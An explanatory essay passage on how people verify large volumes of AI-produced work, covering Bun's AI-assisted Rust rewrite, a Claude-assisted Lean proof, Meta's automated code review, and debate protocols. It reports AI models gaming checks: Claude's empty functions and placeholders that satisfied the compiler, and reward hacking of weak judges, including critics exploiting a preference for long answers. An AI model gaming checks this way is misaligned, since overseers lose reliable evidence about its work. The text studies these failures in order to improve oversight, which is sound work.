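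Claude had also left a placeholder of 64 where the original program had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test would have caught this only if it had created hundreds of thousands of file names. Another regression crashed Bun when it read certain text files with an odd number of bytes, because the Rust version, unlike the Zig version, did not ignore the last byte.

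The compiler missed some memory errors too. In one case, Bun called a C library to close a connection, and the Rust code released memory that the library still needed. Rust's compiler can't examine C, so the code compiled. One of the AI reviewers caught the mistake before the merge. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) uses this bug to show the limits of Rust's guarantees.

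Rust makes programmers mark such code as "unsafe". About 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks in July. Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the rewrite has so many of these blocks that it didn't deliver the promised memory safety. That seems too harsh, because the marks at least show reviewers where to look. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read the 27,000 or so unsafe lines in about 70 hours. A proper review would take longer, since the reader also has to check how the surrounding code uses those lines.

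The new version seems to leak less memory. When Sumner used Bun to package the same project 2,000 times in a row, the last Zig version ended up using 6,745 megabytes and the Rust version 609. The team had also improved its tools for finding leaks, so the change of language doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### Were the tests good enough?

Bun's tests had failed to catch many bugs in the Zig code, so Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, sees no reason to trust them to catch the bugs in a million unreviewed lines of Rust (*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, 2026). Sumner's own figures partly support this objection. The tests evidently didn't stop the team from releasing the last Zig version with 128 bugs that the Rust version later fixed. They also didn't catch the 19 regressions before the merge.

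However, testing was easier for the translation than it had been before. The new program only had to behave like the old one, including its bugs, so an old bug that the tests missed would leave users no worse off. The old program could also supply the right answer for any input that the tests didn't cover. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who expects people to dismiss the project as simple because there was "an oracle to compare against", and thinks this undersells it. Still, having the old program to compare against is an important advantage that a model writing a new program from scratch wouldn't have.

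Besides the tests, Rust's compiler checked the code for the kind of memory error that the tests had missed in Zig, and AI models reviewed every line. These checks don't completely answer Kelley, because a new mistake could still get through if it wasn't a memory error, no test covered it and the AI reviewers overlooked it.

Kelley also argues that programmers remove bugs mainly by spending time on them, whatever the language. AkitaOnRails, who supports the rewrite, put the case for Zig to two AI models, one of them Anthropic's. According to the resulting analysis, Rust catches more mistakes early, but a thorough reorganization of the Zig code might also have worked, and nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

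Sumner and Kelley also disagreed about fuzzing. Sumner wrote that the team had been fuzzing Bun around the clock before the rewrite, while Kelley recalled Bun's developers saying in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Sumner responded with links to the fuzzing work, which dates from November 2025. The calls may have taken place before then, in which case both could be right.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks teams can repeat the method if they have an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many projects lack one or the other.

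Bun's team has since added more tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. These tests are useful because neither Bun's developers nor Claude chose their requirements. In August, Bun passed 403 of 415 tests for Node's web server functions, but only 22 of 110 for its debugging interface. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues in October. It is unclear how many of those issues came from the rewrite.

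Computers are doing a growing share of the checking. Piirainen counted 15,800 changes by the project's AI agent in the month before the August release, compared with 790 by Sumner. More than 5,000 proposed changes were still waiting for a decision.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis shows the difference between testing cases and proving a theorem. It is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and its zeros are the inputs for which its value is zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are well understood. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2.

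In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that a team had confirmed this rule for zeros up to a height of 100 million, where height means distance from the real number line. The team used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The work came to 240 million lines, including comments and blank lines, and took more than 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer. A zero above that height could still have broken the rule.

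A week later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof for all heights, which he had produced with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which one person reading 400 lines an hour would need 21 working years to get through. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification rests on four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on November 12, eight days before the proof appeared, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*:

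1. Is the formal statement of the theorem correct?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid?

Programs can answer the last three questions. To answer the fourth, Lean breaks the proof into elementary logical steps, and a much smaller program, called the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. The checkers don't have to trust the author, because a correct kernel rejects an invalid step whether a person or an AI wrote it.

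A bug in the kernel could let an invalid step through, so people also ran other kernels, written by different programmers in different languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that Lean's own kernel accepted every one. An independent kernel, nanoda, checked the full proof in under 28 minutes and also accepted it. To pass, an invalid proof would have had to exploit bugs in all of these programs. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, but the kernels, not Claude, produced the verdicts, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

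The proof could also have rested on a bad assumption. Lean accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof, and authors can add their own. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones. Roughly, these let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, treat related objects as the same, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. Sutherland also compared 8,322 files from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics the proof relies on, with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition.

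### What people still had to read

People still had to answer Buzzard's first question by reading the formal statement, because no program can confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the statements of the main results take up a little over twenty lines.

The line about the zeta function was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. Two separate programs confirmed that his theorem matched that line exactly.

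Readers also have to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, since the statement would be worthless if it were about some other function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how the people who wrote the definition also proved that the function it defines has known properties of zeta, such as a value of π²/6 at 2 and no zeros with real part 1 or more. A wrong definition would be unlikely to give a function with all of these properties.

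Such mistakes are easy to make in Lean. People often introduce the zeta function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which has a finite value only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. Mathematicians use another method to extend the function to other values of *s*. In Lean, an infinite sum without a finite value counts as 0 by convention. If someone had defined the function by this sum everywhere, it would have been zero throughout the region the Riemann hypothesis is about, and a few lines of valid Lean would have "disproved" the hypothesis.

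Alpöge's release also proved similar results for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The three lines stating these results were new, so they needed closer reading. Artificial Wasteland checked what would happen to the statements if each clause were removed in turn. Two of the new lines cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. They would be false if they also covered zeros whose real part is exactly 0, because some of the functions have such zeros.

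People tend to notice an error like that, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Errors that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose the theorem had covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1. There are none, so every kernel would have accepted a short proof that established nothing new, and only a reader who knew the mathematics would have noticed.

People could certify the proof without understanding it. Cornelißen wrote two days after its release that nobody had understood it yet. A version of only 76,000 lines followed on November 25, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks confirmed it too. One person could read that version in about five weeks. Reading it would add little to the evidence that the theorem is true, but it might show mathematicians why the theorem is true.

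### When the specification is incomplete

A correct proof can still leave people exposed if its specification omits something they need. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, the two sides exchange four messages to set up a secret key. Researchers had proved that this exchange kept the key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could resend one of the messages to make the device reinstall the same key. This reset a counter that must never repeat a value under the same key, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

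The proof was correct. The key stayed secret, and both sides were who they claimed to be. But the formal description didn't require a device to install each key only once, presumably because nobody had thought of it.

Omissions from a specification matter more when an AI model is trying to satisfy it, since the model may find a solution that no programmer would consider. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, much as Claude's empty functions satisfied the Rust compiler. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

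Overseers can test a specification before relying on it by trying it on examples with known answers, proving familiar facts from it as Mathlib's contributors did, or removing a clause to see what changes. They should be careful about letting the model that does the work write the specification. If a model mistakenly set the benefit cap at $500 in the function, it would probably use the same figure in the tests.

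### Which parts of a legal code or genome can be checked this way

Most legal judgments have no specification to check against. A computer can't test whether a provision creates a crime unless somebody first defines "crime" precisely enough for a program to apply, and writing that definition is most of the difficulty. The statute is the nearest thing to a specification, but people disagree about what it means, and courts may take years to settle the question.

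Rules that set out a calculation are an exception. Pensions, taxes and unemployment benefits often follow formulas, so programmers can write them as code, as researchers did with the tax rule for home sales. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) translated France's family benefit rules into a programming language designed for statutes and found a bug in the official calculator. An overseer could run thousands of invented families through such a program, compare the results with a model's answers, and investigate every difference. Lawyers would still have to check the translation, and some conditions, such as whether a person left a job for "good cause", require human judgment.

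Computers can also check simpler facts across an entire legal code, such as whether each cross-reference leads to a section that still exists, or whether a passage the model quotes appears in the statute. A search of a case database should have exposed the 11 invented citations in the Georgia divorce case, but it wouldn't have shown whether the four real cases supported the lawyer's argument.

Some judgments about the human genome follow from known rules. Each group of three DNA letters in the protein-coding part of a gene stands for a particular amino acid or for a stop signal, so a computer can check every claim that a variant changes an amino acid or cuts a protein short. It can't work out from those rules whether the change makes a person ill. Nobody designed the genome, so no document sets out what each part is supposed to do.

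A computer can compare a model's predictions about many genetic variants at once with laboratory measurements of protein activity, such as those for 1,519 variants in *BRCA1*. Like a test suite, these measurements are a partial specification. They cover only the variants and the function that the laboratory measured, and they contain some experimental error. A variant that performs normally in the experiment may still cause disease, for example by disrupting splicing. The experiment would not detect this if the laboratory added the finished coding sequence to the cells, because that sequence doesn't need to be spliced.

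## Using AI models to check AI models

A computer can't test most AI judgments about a legal code or a genome against a specification, and experts have time to read only a sample. Another AI model can read them all, so overseers often use one to check them.

The pressure to use AI models to check AI models is easiest to see in software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change that a person merges rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures suggest that each developer now produces about three times as much code. AI agents account for over 80% of the growth in changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review.

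Other companies report similar problems. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45%, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI code review and so had an interest in these results. 82% said that developers still manually review most or all of what AI writes, but only 26% were very confident that they understood it as well as code written by people.

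### How Meta decides what people read

Meta no longer has a person review every change before merging it. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), picks out changes that seem safe enough to merge without one. A "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change. Most changes have to pass three stages:

1. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code that requires additional reviews and other sensitive material. Many AI-written changes come from a runbook, a stored set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each runbook needs a clean record, with no production incidents in the past 60 days and few changes that people rejected or undid.
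2. A machine-learning model gives the change a risk score, which predicts how likely it is to cause a production incident. In some parts of Meta, the safest 50% of changes from trusted runbooks can continue, compared with 20% from other AI sources. The default for changes written by people is 5%.
3. A language model reads the code and looks for risks such as logic errors and security flaws. To approve the change, it must put every edit in a safe category, such as formatting or new tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

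If an AI-written change passes, it merges after a delay, during which someone can reject it but nobody has to look at it. If a person wrote the change, they can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterward. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that also meets those needs no human review. Changes that fail any stage go to a human reviewer.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. The median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower than with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.

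RADAR handles the changes least likely to fail, so the failure rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have about a thirteenth of the incident rate of the riskiest 10%, whoever reviewed them. This difference in risk could explain much of the difference in failure rates.

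The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR didn't merge 38% of the changes it reviewed. If all the failures came from the ones it merged, their revert rate would be about half that of other changes, rather than a third.

Both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. An engineer may fix a bug without undoing the change that caused it, and a security flaw may cause no incident for years. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring about those incidents, but Meta could learn more by having people review a random sample of approved changes before they merge.

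### Splitting a judgment into parts

RADAR judges one change at a time. A judgment about a whole corpus, such as "no provision in this legal code lets an agency search a home without a warrant", is too large for a person to check directly. One way to make it checkable is decomposition, which means splitting the question into parts, answering each part and combining the answers.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI researchers used decomposition to train a version of GPT-3 to summarize novels and other books. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They needed only the passage or group of summaries being summarized,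 so they didn't have to read the book. Having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

People who had read the books then rated the summaries. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, similar to the average human-written summary. The summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, one model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir mentioned a woman called Laura with aggressive breast cancer but didn't explain who she was or why she mattered.

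Current models can read a whole book at once, but breaking a task into parts still helps people check their work. For a legal code, a model could judge each provision, combine those judgments into a statement about each chapter, and combine the chapter statements into one about the whole code. An overseer could then check any statement against the few it was based on, and anyone who doubts a conclusion could trace it back to the text.

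However, decomposition shrinks each check without reducing the number of checks. If every statement rests on ten others and the tree has a million provisions at the bottom, there are 111,111 combining steps to check in addition to the provisions.

### How a debate finds one error among a million

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to reduce the number of checks. One model, here called the proposer, defends a judgment, and another, the critic, tries to show that it is wrong. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which model wins.

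Suppose the proposer claims that none of a million provisions allows a search without a warrant. It splits them into ten groups of 100,000 and claims that no group contains such a provision. The critic picks a group that it says does contain one. The proposer splits that group into ten, and the critic picks again. After six rounds, one provision is left, and that is the only one the judge has to read. If the proposer is right, the critic cannot lead the judge to such a provision, so the critic loses.

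In software, the critic might say that a function returns the wrong value. The proposer traces through the function to defend it, and the critic disputes one call to a library. Eventually, they may disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge may need to read very little. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the critic challenges one of them. The judge reads the location of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million yes-or-no steps, this comes to about 23 bits (yes-or-no values).

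The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the error if there is one. In practice, debate also requires a judge who can decide the last step correctly, and a critic that tries to win rather than cooperate with the proposer. A critic trained by the same company on the same data as the proposer might make the same mistake and leave a wrong claim unchallenged.

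### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest proposer may be able to win by making an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose the proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims must be false, but the critic cannot identify which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose.

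Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments also came up in earlier experiments in which people debated physics problems. An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because it may also be long, and nearly every step the judge checks in either argument will be right.

Prover-estimator debate tries to solve this by giving the critic an easier task. The critic estimates the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The proposer then picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward that depends on how far off the estimate was.

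In the factoring example, the critic can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The proposer doesn't know where the factors are either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the critic's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the proposer splits that claim into ten and does the same, the critic will be off by about one point. The proposer therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

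The researchers proved that the critic can do this, on average, with computing effort comparable to the proposer's. But their bound on the effort grows very quickly with the number of branches. For ten branches it includes a factor of about a billion, so a practical version would probably need to split each claim into only two or three. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

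An honest proposer can still lose if its argument is too fragile, meaning that small errors in the parts could change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a claim that most published papers support some method. If the proposer says that two-thirds support it when no majority does, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed as supporting it. That is at least a quarter of the papers on the list, so a critic who checks one at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the false claim. But if the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the method, one mistake would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

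Li and colleagues' protocol lets the critic win immediately by showing that an argument is this fragile. Otherwise, the critic picks a part of the argument at random, using probabilities calculated to give it a good chance of finding a false one. Their guarantee holds for every question, not only on average as in prover-estimator debate.

The claim about warrantless searches is fragile because a single exception makes it false. A critic that doesn't know where the exception is has a one in ten chance of picking the right group at each step, and a one in a million chance of reaching the exception in six steps, the same as if it picked a provision at random. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The six-step shortcut therefore depends on a critic that has already found the exception.

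### When the error is in no single branch

Relational errors, such as the mismatched units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's software, are harder for both methods. A model that reviewed the two programs separately could have correctly judged that each worked as intended, and only the conclusion that they worked together would have been wrong.

With decomposition, the summary of each program might well leave out the units, and a person combining the summaries then couldn't notice the mismatch. The overseer could require every summary to state the units, but only after realizing that units might matter. A summary that included everything that might matter would be about as long as the original program.

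Debate can do better if the critic may challenge how the parts fit together. A critic that noticed the mismatch could show the judge one line from each program, which would take a minute to check. But if the rules made it choose one program to dispute, it would lose, because each program was fine on its own. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily tell whether the parts, if true, would establish the whole, but the orbiter's engineers apparently didn't see that programs that were each correct would not work together.

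The proposer could instead make a separate claim about every pair of items. For a code of 100,000 provisions, a debate with ten branches at each level could reach any of the roughly 5 billion pairs in ten steps. The critic would still have to know which pair to aim for. If it didn't, it could object that one conflict would disprove the claim that there are none, and under Li and colleagues' rules it would then win even if the code had no conflicts. The proposer could make a claim that one conflict wouldn't disprove, such as that under 1% of the pairs conflict, but that claim could be true of a code with almost 50 million conflicts.

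### What happened in experiments

Recent experiments have tested short debates about single questions rather than searches through a large tree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known science and technology. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions.

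| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, though their accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. The results for AI judges were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but this could be due to chance. Gemma, a small open model, ended up slightly worse than guessing.

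Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why the results vary. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticized answers, and the weaker one judged them. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

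Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In one critic-judge pair that didn't improve, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, tending instead to summarize the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could measure both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange, which reduces the computation needed.

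Debate may be more useful when developers train a model on a judge's verdicts. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers reached 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3%.

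The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error.

### When models make the same mistakes

A second model is much less useful as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which model was right. Some of the agreement may come from the questions,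 since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same reasoning as the design effect, the average of three such forecasts is worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research. The comparison may also overstate the difference between models and humans, because two good forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens.

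More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found substantially higher rates for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or underlying design. Agreement on correct answers doesn't inflate this measure. But some of the increase may be less worrying than it looks, because more accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

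These studies measured shared wrong answers, not how many errors a checker misses, but an invented example shows what could happen. Suppose an overseer tests a checker on 1,000 known errors, 900 from other developers' models and 100 from the checker's own model family. The checker catches 95% of the first group (855) and 45% of the second (45), or 90% overall. The overseer then uses it to check judgments by another model from the checker's family, which contain 2,000 errors. Based on the 90% figure, the overseer would expect the checker to miss 200 errors, but at a 45% catch rate it would miss 1,100.

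Two independent checkers that each caught 90% of 2,000 errors would together miss only about 20. Adding a second checker from the same model family as the first might hardly help, because it would probably miss many of the same errors.

### Making the checker more independent

Choosing a checker from a different developer probably helps, but not enough to make the checks independent, since the correlation between GPT-4o and Claude in the forecasting study was 0.82. Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel mixed models from three developers. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the whole difference.

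In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. An overseer who uses such a panel should therefore collect each judge's answer before the judges discuss anything.

Giving the checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. Even a second copy of the first model could find out that San Francisco's redevelopment agency no longer exists if it searched state law as well as the city's code. A checker is also less likely to simply accept a plausible explanation if it can't see the first model's reasoning, which Sumner withheld from the AI reviewers for Bun.

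### Planting errors to test the checker

Overseers can test a checker by giving it known errors. For example, they can take 200 judgments that experts have confirmed, reverse the answers, and mix them with the judgments the checker will review. If the checker flags 180 of the 200, it catches about 90% of planted errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Overseers should also count how many correct judgments it flags, because a checker that flagged everything would catch every planted error.

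Planting known errors in a model's work can help estimate how many real errors remain after another model checks it. If the checker catches 90% of the planted errors and finds 900 real ones, that rate implies that there were 1,000 real errors and that it missed 100. But the calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the checker catches only 45% of the real errors because it shares the first model's misunderstandings, there were 2,000 and it missed 1,100.

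Randomly reversed answers are probably too easy to catch. A checker may flag a murder statute labeled as civil, yet approve the mistakes about fines that models in its own family tend to make. A sampling audit can give the overseer more realistic test cases. In the earlier example, experts found 36 errors in 400 random judgments. If the checker flagged only 16 of those 36, its catch rate would be about 44%, with an interval of roughly 30% to 60%. Though imprecise, this estimate would show that the 90% figure doesn't apply to this model's errors.

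The overseer should plant relational errors separately, for example by changing a definition in one chapter so that a judgment about another chapter becomes wrong. A checker that reads one chapter at a time might catch nearly all the local errors but none of the relational ones.
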